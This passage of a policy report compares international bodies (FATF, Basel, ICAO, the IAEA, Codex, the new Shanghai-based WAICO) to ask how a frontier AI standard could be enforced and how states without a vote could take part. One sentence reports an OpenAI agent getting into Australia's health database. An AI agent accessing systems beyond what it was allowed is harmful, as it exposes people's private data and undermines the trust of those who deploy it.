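The FATF's "grey list" names countries under increased monitoring because of serious weaknesses. When South Africa left the list in October 2025, no full member country remained on it. The next additions included Kuwait and Papua New Guinea, according to AMLP Forum's *FATF updated consolidated assessment ratings*, even though Kuwait has an indirect place in the FATF.

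Full members of the FATF have also been on the list, including Iceland from 2019 to 2020, Türkiye from 2021 to 2024, and South Africa from 2023. Iceland is a rich country, and it also has the weakest record of the three EEA states outside the EU. Its small administration explains its problems in both systems more easily than voting rights do.

The United States avoided the FATF's list even though its 2016 evaluation rated it non-compliant with four recommendations, including the one on identifying the real owners of companies. Its other ratings were good enough to keep it below the threshold for listing. Congress passed a law on company ownership in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies from reporting under it. The United States helped to found the FATF and is able to keep a register of company owners.

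In *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022), political scientist Julia Morse argues that countries on the FATF's list change their laws because banks and investors treat listing as a warning and become more reluctant to do business with them. Listed governments were quicker than others to make financing terrorism a crime in line with the FATF's standard, especially where the economy depended on foreign capital. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country is listed.

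Morse's research shows that a state can change its laws quickly to meet a standard it had no vote on, if investors care about the result. But laws are easier to observe than their enforcement, and the FATF's own ratings suggest that enforcement often lags behind. A government under market pressure over frontier AI could likewise pass the example rule within months and take years to find people who understand the tests.

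### Banking rules that outsiders copy

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, made up of central banks and regulators from 27 jurisdictions, writes the main international standards for how much capital banks must hold against losses. Its standards have no legal force, but members commit to adopting them. SUERF's *Proportionality in banking regulation* points out that countries outside the Committee have no obligation to do so.

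In *The Basel framework in 100 jurisdictions*, Hohl, Sison and colleagues (2018) found that all 100 jurisdictions they studied had adopted some version of the Basel Committee's capital rules, even though none was on the Committee. Most had also introduced some form of its liquidity rules, which require banks to keep enough cash or assets they can sell quickly, and its rules on large loans to a single borrower.

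The members themselves have been slow to apply the Committee's latest package, which they had agreed to implement by January 2023. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision reported that, by the end of September 2025, the revised credit risk rules applied in about 80% of member jurisdictions and the revised market risk rules in nearly 40%. Only about a third had all the revised standards fully in place, and India and Türkiye had none, according to *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall*. In March 2026 the heads of the members' central banks and supervisors said that about 75% of jurisdictions had implemented the package or would do so shortly, according to MLex's *Central bank governors, supervisors cite progress on full Basel III implementation* (2026).

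The United States has had the capacity to adopt the Basel package. Its banks lobbied hard against an earlier draft, and the newer American proposals depart from the Basel text in several places. They would lower the core capital requirements of the largest banks by 4.8%, according to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III*. The EU postponed its market risk rules to January 2027, partly because it did not want its banks to face them before their American competitors did. Governments with rival frontier developers could delay a safety test for the same reason, even after voting for it.

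These figures do not show that outsiders comply better than members, because the Committee measures its members against a complete package with a fixed date, while Hohl and colleagues counted any version of the older rules. Outsiders can also choose the parts that suit them. The Global Solutions Initiative reports that in 2015, 90 of 100 surveyed non-members were applying or preparing parts of the second Basel framework, and 81 were applying or preparing parts of the third.

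Many poorer countries outside the Basel Committee adopted its standards, which were designed for large international banks, although their own banking systems are much simpler. The Global Solutions Initiative doubts that the standards are the best way to regulate banks in such countries. Capacity alone can't explain why so many countries adopted them. Research led by Emily Jones at Oxford found that governments wanted to reassure foreign investors, local banks expanding abroad wanted rules that foreign regulators would recognise, and officials followed their peers and the advice of the IMF and World Bank.

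Having no vote may therefore lower the quality of the rules without lowering adoption rates. A country can adopt a standard that fits it badly, assign scarce staff to it and still look compliant in a survey.

### What aviation audits show about capacity

Aviation comes closest to showing how a state's capacity affects compliance when formal duties are the same, because every ICAO member has the same obligations under the Chicago Convention. ICAO's auditors ask a long list of questions about a state's laws, licensing, inspections, accident investigations and other safety work. The state's score is the percentage of questions on which it meets the requirement.

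In the early 2020s the world average score was a little under 70%, and the African average was around 60%. The best-performing states scored above 90%. Differences in money and trained staff are the most likely explanation, because a civil aviation authority can't inspect aircraft or license pilots properly without qualified people, and airlines can often pay them more. Differences in formal obligations cannot explain the gap.

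Regional averages are a crude measure because Africa has both strong and weak aviation authorities. States with the same duties also differ in representation. The Chicago Convention gives states of chief importance in air transport a claim to seats on the council that adopts the standards. These states often have the best-funded regulators, so wealth and influence tend to go together. Comparing rich and poor states that have never sat on the council would better isolate the effect of regulatory capacity on compliance.

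Expertise doesn't guarantee compliance either. In 2022 Russia had the necessary experts and a vote on the council, but it broke the Chicago Convention's rule against registering an aircraft in two countries at once to keep its airlines flying. After sanctions required the owners of leased foreign aircraft to take them back, Russia put hundreds of them on its own register while they were still on other countries' registers.

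### How strong each record is

| Record | What it supports | Main problem | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEA, transposition deficit to May 2026 | Rich states without a vote carry out accepted rules about as reliably as voters | Disputed and delayed laws do not count as late | Moderate |
| EEA, backlog to June 2026 | Outsiders apply new rules later | The two-step procedure causes delay by itself, and the EU can also cause it | Strong for delay, weak for unwillingness |
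| EU members, 1979–2012 | Good bureaucracy goes with fewer breaches, and voting power with more | Every state had a vote, and votes depend on population | Moderate for bureaucracy, weak for having no vote |
| States that joined the EU from 2004 | States can comply well with laws made before they had a vote | Membership was a large reward, and the EU helped to build capacity | Moderate |
| FATF ratings | Laws improve faster than their enforcement | Full members are richer, and examiners differ | Strong for the gap between law and practice, very weak on votes |
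| FATF grey list | Market pressure can change laws without a vote | New laws may go unenforced | Moderate |
| Basel standards | States adopt rules they neither voted on nor have to follow | Outsiders choose which parts to adopt | Strong for partial adoption, weak for full compliance |
| Aviation audits | States with equal duties perform very differently, probably because of capacity | Richer states also have more seats on the council | Moderate |

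## Inspections, penalties and the states a frontier AI standard needs

Countries on the FATF's grey list changed their laws quickly because banks and investors were watching. Investors can't see an unreleased AI model, so a frontier AI body would have to arrange its own inspections and penalties. It would need help with both from governments that have developers, chip factories or large data centres on their territory. Most of these governments would have no vote in a body run by the United States and China.

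### Five duties and the states that matter for each

The example rule on testing before release would first require states to pass laws, and those of the United States and China would matter most. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. The count is two years old and includes models below the frontier, but nearly all the leading developers are still in those two countries. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next-closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, and France, where Mistral is based, are among the most likely locations for that developer.

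Governments would also have to report large training runs and serious incidents. A developer can train in a data centre abroad, so the standard would need to require both the home state and the host state to report, or each might leave it to the other. Almost any state could have an incident to report, as Australia found when an OpenAI agent got into its health database.

Outside evaluators need access to a model before its release, so they mostly need access to laboratories in the United States and China. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues goes further by giving inspectors continuing physical access to AI chips at first, because remote methods of checking what chips are doing are immature. The treaty would also restrict research on better training methods, and governments would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible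 because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

The supply of chips depends on a different set of countries. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly 90% of the most advanced processors, although it has begun to produce some in Arizona. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals. American companies design the leading chips and make some of the factory equipment.

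Data centres are more widely spread than chip factories, but the largest are still concentrated in a few countries. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in Epoch's database of AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The database covered only a minority of the world's AI computing. That year, researchers at the University of Oxford counted 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI.

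A strict standard would involve many more states. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which many universities could afford, so most governments would have chips to monitor.

| Duty | Needed, with a vote on a US-China council | Needed, without a vote |
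|---|---|---|
| Pass and enforce a testing law | United States, China | Britain and France, as the next developers emerge |
| Report training runs and incidents | United States, China | Host states, and any state where an agent does harm |
| Admit evaluators and inspectors | United States, China | Host states such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates |
| Control the supply of chips | United States; China for its own chips | Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan |
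| Monitor data centres | United States, China | About 30 other states now, and most states under a 16-chip limit |

The gap between who must enforce limits and who votes on them is widest for chips, since Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would have to enforce limits they had no vote on. American pressure can partly replace a vote as a way to get their cooperation. In 2023, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict exports of chipmaking machines to China after talks with the United States. But they acted as American allies, and they might be less willing to give up sales for limits that the United States and China had set together.

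### Who decides that a state has broken the rules

The chemical weapons treaty has one of the fastest procedures on paper. Under Article IX and the treaty's annex on verification, a challenge inspection works like this:

1. A state names a suspected site and sends its request to the council and the Director-General at the same time.
2. The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. This takes three-quarters of all council members, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.
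3. The Director-General passes the request to the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its border.
4. The accused state must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. It may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over what they see. They normally have up to 84 hours to inspect.
5. The council reviews the report and decides whether the state has broken the treaty. It can recommend penalties to the plenary, and the most serious cases can go to the UN.

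States cannot prevent an inspection by prolonging the debate, but no state requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. A state that requests an inspection has to name a site, which can expose its intelligence sources, and the accused state may request one in return.

Under the treaty by Scher and colleagues, either of the council's two members, the United States and China, could apparently block an inspection of itself. Barring both accuser and accused from voting would leave nobody to stop an inspection that one requested of the other. Each could then reliably check its rival, but would have to accept frequent and perhaps malicious requests.

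The IAEA has a slower procedure. Its inspectors report a suspected breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board finds a breach, it calls on the state to remedy it and reports it to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can do this by simple majority. In February 2006, 27 of its 35 members voted to report Iran to the Security Council, three voted against and five abstained. Iran was not on the Board. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on 23 December, more than ten months later. At the rate METR measured in 2026, AI models' time horizon would grow nearly eightfold in that time.

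A referral would also do little against the states that matter most to frontier AI, because the United States and China can both veto sanctions in the Security Council. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions.

Cutting off a state's market access does not require the Security Council. Under the plan that Trager and colleagues proposed, the organisation would withdraw a state's certificate, and other states' trade laws would then shut out its AI products. Similarly, a committee under the treaty on trade in endangered species can already recommend that countries stop trading in listed species with a state that persistently breaks the rules. Losing market access hurts small exporters most. American and Chinese developers have such large markets at home that other countries might drop the restrictions before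 those developers gave in.

### Accused states and states outside the council

Treaties differ on whether an accused state may vote in its own case. The Chicago Convention bars a member of ICAO's council from voting on a dispute to which it is a party. The chemical weapons treaty excludes the accused state from the decision, made within 12 hours, on whether to block a requested inspection, but lets it take part in the later review of the inspectors' report. The IAEA's statute has no similar exclusion for findings of non-compliance.

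Excluding the accused state from the vote works well on a council of 35 or 41 members, because plenty of neutral states remain. On a council of two, it would let the accuser decide alone whether the other had broken the rules. The accused would be unlikely to accept that, so a two-power council would need someone else to decide, perhaps its technical body or a panel of outside states.

A council can inspect a state without a seat on it if the state has agreed to inspections. Kazakhstan accepted IAEA inspectors for decades while no regional group would let it stand for the agency's Board, and Taiwan accepts them without being a member of the agency. A council can also judge an absent state. Russia lost its seat on ICAO's council in 2022, and in 2025 the council found that Russia had broken international air law when a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014.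 Russia, which had withdrawn from the proceedings, rejected the finding and appealed to the International Court of Justice.

An AI council could legally inspect and judge an advisory member, but punishing it would be harder. International organisations often punish a member by suspending its vote, as the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention did to Syria in 2021, but an advisory member has no vote to lose. The council would have to threaten the member's chip supply, trade or funding, and these penalties would hurt the poorest members most.

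### What excluded states can do

A government's simplest response to an AI treaty is not to join. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, then announced its withdrawal in 2003. Under most of the proposals, a government outside an AI treaty would lose access to chips, but it might not care much if it had no plans for large data centres.

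A state can also host AI development that other states restrict, whether or not it has joined the standard-setting body. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing data for training an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, because American rules made such chips difficult to buy in China. The engineers planned to train the model there and take it home. A developer that wanted to avoid a safety test could also train its model abroad, and the host government would earn money from it.

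A member that doesn't want to break openly with the body can delay the body's inspectors. A few days' delay matters more for AI than for chemical weapons. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model, which take up about 670 gigabytes at one byte each. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second could send them abroad in about nine minutes. The chemical weapons treaty lets inspectors watch vehicles leaving a suspected site while they wait for access, but that wouldn't detect a model being sent over a cable.

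Chips are much harder to hide, because a large cluster fills buildings and uses as much electricity as a town. Inspectors who arrived several days late could still count the chips and compare the power records with the operator's reports. But they might not find out what the chips had trained unless devices or staff had been on site beforehand, which is why Scher and colleagues want continuing access.

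The most ambitious response is for dissatisfied states to build a rival organisation to challenge the rules of an existing one. Julia Morse and Robert Keohane have called this "competitive regime creation". Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, apply the term to the body that China proposed in 2025.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

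On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The countries included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, 12 Asian countries and 10 African ones, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Eight more countries (Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam) signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

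SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 WAICO members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. It cites a Chinese estimate that these countries have nearly half of the world's territory and population, though UN figures suggest their share of the population is closer to 40%. Apart from China, none is a leading developer of frontier AI or a main supplier of advanced chips or chipmaking machines, though Malaysia has many large data centres. Three members (Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa) also signed the Finnish-Norwegian call at its launch, so these governments do not see the two projects as mutually exclusive.

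The agreement is public, and Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has analysed its articles. The agreement is much simpler than Huang's personal design for the organisation and creates only a Council and a Secretariat. Every member state sits in the Council, so it is a plenary in the sense used here, and no smaller body takes decisions between its sessions.

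The Council decides by consensus. If it cannot reach one "after every effort has been exhausted", two-thirds of the members present and voting can adopt a decision. At least two-thirds of all members must attend. No member has a veto or extra votes in the rules that Magliveras describes, so China could lose a vote. The smallest majorities look like this if everyone who attends votes:

| Members | Needed for a quorum | Votes needed to pass |
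|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

Magliveras gives slightly lower figures, 13 votes for 29 members and one vote for three, which would be enough only if some members abstained. The larger worry is still that a few states could make the organisation's early decisions, including those on its finances and on who else may join, because the agreement takes effect after just three ratifications.

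China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November 2026, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* reported that Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says both the agreement and the Russian decree took effect on 26 November. That date may apply only to the decree, because no third ratification appears to have been announced by early December.

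Any state may apply for membership, subject to the Council's approval, and may leave with a year's notice. The Council can admit other states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, according to SESEC, so ASEAN could become an advisory member alongside the seven of its eleven member states that have votes. Members pay according to a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which has a special class for the least developed countries. Companies and individuals may also contribute if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's aims, so a developer could help fund the body that coordinates the standards for its products.

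The organisation deals only with civilian AI. Its tasks include matching countries that need AI with suppliers, building skills, encouraging open-source development and aligning "governance rules and technical standards". Magliveras does not list inspections or penalties among its functions, but thinks it could produce legally binding principles. For now, the organisation could not enforce the example rule. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in November that it would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, Yicai reported.

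### How far it is a rival

Before the signing, Guey and colleagues compared the planned organisation with 14 other AI institutions and agreements. They rated how strongly each founding text emphasised various principles, then added the ratings for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracted those for rights and safety. The Chinese proposal scored +2, the Council of Europe's convention −1.5 and the EU's AI Act −2. Six of the eight Western-led texts scored zero for attention to the AI gap between rich and poor countries. Only China's 2023 initiative combined a clear emphasis on sovereignty and development, at +1.5 or more, with membership open to every state.

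The scores are the researchers' own judgements and, as the researchers acknowledge, compare a founding statement with detailed laws. Still, the scores help to explain why a government might join the organisation, which offers training and technology and does not require members to share political values. A frontier AI body that imposed inspections and duties on the same government and gave it only an advisory seat would look unattractive by comparison.

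The two could coexist if one handled safety and the other development. Guterres seemed to see no conflict between the organisation and the UN. He attended the launch and said AI cannot be governed by a handful of countries or companies, and that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*. Conflict would become likely if a US-led body cut off chips to states that failed its inspections, because those states could then ask China for chips and adopt standards from Shanghai. SESEC leaves open whether the organisation will become a genuinely plural body or a way to spread Chinese standards.

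### The UN vote of November 2026

A vote at the UN that month showed how divided governments are over access to AI. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions, approved a resolution that Russia had drafted with Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea. The vote was 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ*. The full Assembly was due to consider the resolution in December.

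The resolution opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies and calls for wider access for developing countries. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reported that the resolution does not cover military uses. Dmitry Chumakov, a Russian diplomat, said Western states objected mainly to the passages on sharing technology and helping poorer countries develop it, and accused them of using pretexts to delay important decisions. Some of these states may have objected to the sponsors as much as to the text.

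General Assembly resolutions on such subjects do not bind states, so governments could vote either way with few consequences. The 79 votes in favour were 58% of those cast for or against, which is enough for a simple majority. The resolution would have failed under the World AI Cooperation Organization's fallback rule, which requires two-thirds and so would have taken 91 votes.

### Whether only a few states matter

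Some people would conclude from where AI chips and developers are concentrated that including more states adds little to safety. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, and almost all of these pass through a supply chain that a few governments control. The United States and China have most of the developers and computing power. If they agreed on the example rule and the chip suppliers helped, the rule would cover nearly every model that matters, whatever the other 180 or so states thought. Giving those states votes could even weaken the rule, because a majority that wants wider access to AI might oppose the export controls that make a frontier standard enforceable.

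Scher and colleagues largely accept this argument, since they expect a sufficiently worried United States and China to bring in other potential developers or suppress their work. But they also insist that a halt must cover all countries, because otherwise the next-closest developer would continue. The two claims are compatible only if the coalition is able and willing to pressure every government that holds out.

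That would become harder as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put the improvement at about sixfold. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today. If the trend continued and the training took equally long, later developers would need far fewer chips of the same type to match it:

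| Years from now | Chips needed, threefold improvement | Chips needed, sixfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | about 3,300 | about 1,700 |
| 2 | about 1,100 | about 280 |
| 3 | about 370 | about 46 |
| 4 | about 120 | about 8 |

Trager and colleagues suggested licensing data centres with more than about 1,000 chips. The model in this example would fall below that limit after about two years at the slower rate, or about 15 months at the faster one. The treaty by Scher and colleagues would try to stop this trend by restricting research, so every country with capable researchers would have to enforce the restrictions.

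Copying a finished model is an even faster way around the rules, and running a model takes much less hardware than training one. DeepSeek-R1 would fit in the memory of 16 H100s, the largest number that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. If a developer published a dangerous model of that size, or someone stole it, a group in almost any country could use it. Scher and colleagues therefore want training to stop before anyone produces such a model. Otherwise, governments would have to control the use of AI as well as its training.

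Defenders of a small body can answer that if the United States and China kept dangerous models secure and untested ones unreleased, there would be nothing to copy for some time. They can add that better methods will also help the developers with the most chips, so a small country that matches today's best model in three years will still be far behind. That is reassuring if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, but less so if a model can break into a hospital's network, because the hospital may still not have improved its defences by then.

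The number of states a standard needs therefore depends on what it requires and when. A testing rule for the next generation of models could start with the United States, China and perhaps a dozen supplier and host states. Within a few years, a limit on dangerous capabilities might need most governments to cooperate.

A standard can need a government's cooperation without needing its vote. As long as the United States and its allies controlled the supply, a threat to cut off a government's chips could make it comply without having a vote, just as the need for access to markets and capital led Norway and many grey-listed countries to comply. The threat would weaken if China could offer enough good chips, and it would hardly affect a government that already had the chips it wanted. Malaysia, for instance, already has large data centres that foreign developers can rent, and it belongs to a Shanghai-based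 organisation in which it will have a full vote.

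## Ways to give regional members more than advice

Malaysia will have a full vote in the Shanghai organisation, and a government with such a vote has little reason to value an advisory seat elsewhere. A frontier AI body could offer these governments more influence without giving each of them a vote on the council. Existing organisations do this in many ways, from requiring a response to advice to requiring regional consent for every decision. The stronger methods usually take more time, and there is hardly any evidence on whether any of them improves compliance.

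### Replies, funding and guest seats

Advisory members often complain that drafters can ignore them without saying why. Governments advise ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, through its Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), which has a non-voting liaison on the Board. If the Board plans to act against the committee's advice, it must give reasons and look for a solution that both sides accept, according to the committee's *About the GAC*.

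ICANN's Board needs a 60% vote to reject advice that no government formally opposed. *Annex 11* (2016) proposed this rule, and the bylaws now contain it. The Board has 16 voting members, so rejection takes ten votes instead of nine. A single government can remove this extra protection by formally objecting to the advice.

Two cases in BTW Media's *GAC advice and the governmental veto that is not called one* suggest how much the duty achieves. In 2011 the Board approved .XXX, a domain for pornography, despite governments' concerns. Governments had more success at first against .AMAZON, which Brazil and Peru opposed because the Amazon region shares the name. The Board rejected Amazon's application in 2014, but an independent panel later found that the Board had deferred to the governments without judging the merits itself. Amazon eventually got the domain, after the advice had delayed it by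 several years.

An AI body could copy the duty to reply without slowing its work much. If ASEAN proposed a lower capability level in the example rule on testing before release, the drafters might have two weeks to explain publicly why they kept theirs. They could still write an empty answer or lose track of the advice. When the GAC Secretariat (2016) reviewed past advice to ICANN's Board, it could not establish for 16 pieces whether the Board had accepted them.

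A right to a reply is of little use to a government without experts to write proposals. A vote doesn't solve that problem either, as the Codex Alimentarius Commission illustrates. Codex writes international food standards under the WHO and the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, and every member country can vote. Its standards became much more important in 1995, when members of the World Trade Organization agreed to base their food safety measures on them, as Klotz explains in *The Nexus between the World Trade Organization and Codex Alimentarius* (2018).

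Developing countries far outnumbered developed ones at the meetings that adopted Codex standards but had a much smaller part in shaping the drafts, according to Slorach, Kedera and colleagues in *Options for enhancing developing country participation in Codex and IPPC activities*. Most of the data and experts came from developed countries. A more recent study, *Understanding the politics of food regulation and public health*, describes Codex as dominated by powerful food exporters and industry groups.

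From 2004 to 2015, a trust fund helped poorer countries take part in Codex, partly by paying for officials to travel to meetings. A second fund, launched in 2016, focused on building expertise within countries and ran 43 projects involving 62 countries, according to Codex Alimentarius' *Codex Trust Fund*. Its clearest result is a standard for large cardamom, a spice that Bhutan, India and Nepal export. After a joint project that began in 2019, Bhutan proposed the standard and chaired the group that drafted it, with India and Nepal as co-chairs. By late 2025, a Codex committee had agreed on the text and sent it for adoption, according to FAO's *CAC48 / Coming soon*. The money helped a small country start and lead work on a standard, though probably one that no major power wanted to block. The process also took about six years, which is far too long for a test of frontier models.

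Attendance figures are less encouraging. According to FAO's *Report on Codex Alimentarius and Food Safety in the Region* (2010), 58% of Latin American and Caribbean countries attended the Commission's yearly session in both 2006 and 2009, and only slightly more did in between. But the fund reserved 60% of its money for the poorest countries and 10% for upper-middle-income ones, so one would expect a larger effect outside Latin America. Governments in the region complained about this formula, and about travel approvals so slow that airfares doubled.

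The fund depended entirely on donors. By September 2025 several projects had stopped and new ones could not start, according to Food Safety News' *WHO reveals hit to funding for scientific advice* (2025). FAO's *CCEXEC89 / The Executive Committee sets the stage for the Commission* records that two months later the Codex Executive Committee acknowledged the fund was being phased out. No one has measured the fund's effect on compliance, and Codex users still named a lack of local capacity among the barriers to applying Codex texts, according to Food Safety News' *Codex survey shows overall support but areas to improve* (2025). An AI body could avoid depending on donors by paying for experts from its compulsory budget.

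Guest seats are an even smaller concession. Since 2024, the FATF has invited countries from its regional bodies to take part in their own name. According to the FATF, a guest takes part for a year, which covers three plenary meetings, and attends only the open sessions. The FATF President chooses the guests. The scheme favours regions where few FATF members belong to the regional body, according to The Tribune's *Barbados, Namibia, Thailand join FATF guest initiative to boost global fight* (2026).

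Unlike a country in a regional delegation, a guest can speak for itself. But it leaves after a year, about when its officials have learned how the meetings work, and a president who disliked its views could invite a different guest next time. The current President, Giles Thomson, says that guests have given the FATF a deeper understanding of conditions in their regions. There is no evidence that a guest has changed a standard or, so far, that guests comply better. Kenya became a guest in February 2025 and was on the grey list in FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), although a year is a short time to improve enforcement.

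The FATF has since created a more permanent arrangement, a Global Strategy Group of the FATF and its regional bodies, which first met in June 2026, according to WAM's *MENAFATF participates in inaugural Global Strategy Group meeting, FATF meetings in Paris* (2026). In October the FATF agreed to increase support for the least developed countries, where 84% of effectiveness ratings were low, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Guests or regional bodies may have argued for this, but no published source credits them with it.

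### Taking turns and sharing a vote

A rotating seat gives a region a vote without enlarging the council. The UN Security Council has ten elected seats, which are divided among regions. Members serve two-year terms and cannot serve two in a row. Rotation does not slow decisions, but each country waits a long time for its turn. In a region of ten countries with one seat, each country would sit on an AI council for two years in every twenty. At the rate of progress METR measured in 2026, most countries in the region would have no vote during several generations of models.

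A temporary voter is also an easy target for pressure. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a developing country rose by an average of 59% while it sat on the Security Council, which suggests that the United States valued these votes. They did not show that the aid changed any resolution, or examine whether members complied better with resolutions they had voted on.

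Countries can also share a seat permanently. Large members of the IMF have their own director on its board, while smaller ones form groups, called constituencies, that each elect one. The director has the group's combined votes and must cast them all the same way. The ten countries in the earlier example split seven to three over the capability level in the rule. If they shared a director, each had one vote and the majority decided, the director would cast all ten votes for the low level, including those of the three countries that wanted a high one.

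A shared director may need to consult many capitals before a vote, which could take days, even if an AI council needed an answer in hours. Adding directors would make consultation easier but would not add votes. In November 2024 the IMF gave sub-Saharan Africa a third director, which allowed each of the region's directors to speak for fewer countries but left the region's share of the votes unchanged. The third director may still give the region more influence, because the IMF's board rarely votes. Forethought notes that developing countries still complain that they are underrepresented and that loan conditions are too restrictive as a result. There is no good evidence that sharing a director makes a country more likely to keep its promises to the IMF.

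### Regional organisations as members

The European Union is the only regional organisation that is a member of Codex. When it votes on a subject within its powers, it casts one vote for each of its member states present, and those states do not vote themselves. If 20 of the 27 attended, the EU would have 20 votes. This rule is stricter than the one in the newer treaty on industrial designs, which also counts absent member states.

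The arrangement lets the EU negotiate as a bloc. Slorach and his co-authors thought this gave the EU an advantage and that other regions, some of which had little or no similar coordination, would benefit from it too. Even so, Klotz found in a preliminary analysis of more than 850 Codex meetings that the United States was the most central participant. That measure is based on attendance and delegation size, so it is weak evidence of whose positions prevailed.

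Even a large bloc can lose a vote, as the EU did in 2012 when Codex voted 69 to 67 to adopt limits for residues of ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner. The EU still bans the drug, which breaks no Codex rule because Codex standards are formally voluntary. But the EU had 27 votes and still did not accept the result, which counts against the idea that voting on a rule is enough to secure compliance with it.

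The African Union (AU) has had a permanent seat in the G20 since September 2023. The G20 works by consensus and issues no binding rules, so its members mainly influence agendas and statements. Under South Africa's presidency in 2025, finance ministers endorsed a framework on African debt, development banks and the cost of capital, but the United States dropped most of that agenda in 2026, according to Mereja's *AU G20 seat* (2026). When finance ministers met in Asheville that year, the AU accepted the whole statement, while China withheld its support from four paragraphs.

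allAfrica's *Has the AU Successfully Taken Africa's G20 Baton From South Africa?* (2026) suggests that the AU may be waiting for a friendlier presidency under Britain in 2027. It also reports that the AU has not published the strategy its members were supposed to prepare at a retreat in April. An AU official had told the retreat that the seat needed "a rigorous internal mechanism" behind it, according to Zawya's *African Union (AU) Member States Convene to Advance Africa's 2026 G20 Priorities*. It is hard to identify a G20 decision that the AU's seat changed. The 2025 framework came under an African presidency, and South Africa had been a G20 member since 1999.

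The United States then did not invite South Africa to any G20 meeting in 2026, so the AU will be the only African member at the leaders' summit in Miami on 14 December. The AU Commission's chairperson, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, said that the AU had relied on South Africa to voice the continent's expectations, according to The Citizen's *AU chief slams US over SA ban*. A regional body may therefore work best as a member when at least one experienced state from its region is also a member. An AI treaty should also make membership a legal right, because the United States could leave out South Africa only because the G20 has no treaty and its host controls the invitations.

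The Gulf Co-operation Council's full membership of the FATF has had no more visible effect. The FATF put Kuwait on its grey list even though Kuwait belongs to the Council. That is reassuring about the evaluators' independence, but it doesn't show whether the Council's seat has changed a standard.

### Forcing a second look

Some organisations let outsiders delay a decision but not stop it. National parliaments have no vote on EU laws, but they have eight weeks to object that a proposal deals with something member states should handle themselves. If the objections reach a third of the votes given to parliaments for this procedure, or a quarter for some laws on policing and justice, the Commission must review the proposal and give reasons for keeping, changing or withdrawing it.

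Only one of the first three reviews led the Commission to withdraw its proposal. This was a 2012 proposal on the right to strike, which the Commission said lacked political support, and it did not accept the parliaments' argument. It kept its proposals for a European public prosecutor in 2013 and on workers posted abroad in 2016. Objections can therefore stop a proposal with little political support but have much less effect on one that the Commission and most governments want.

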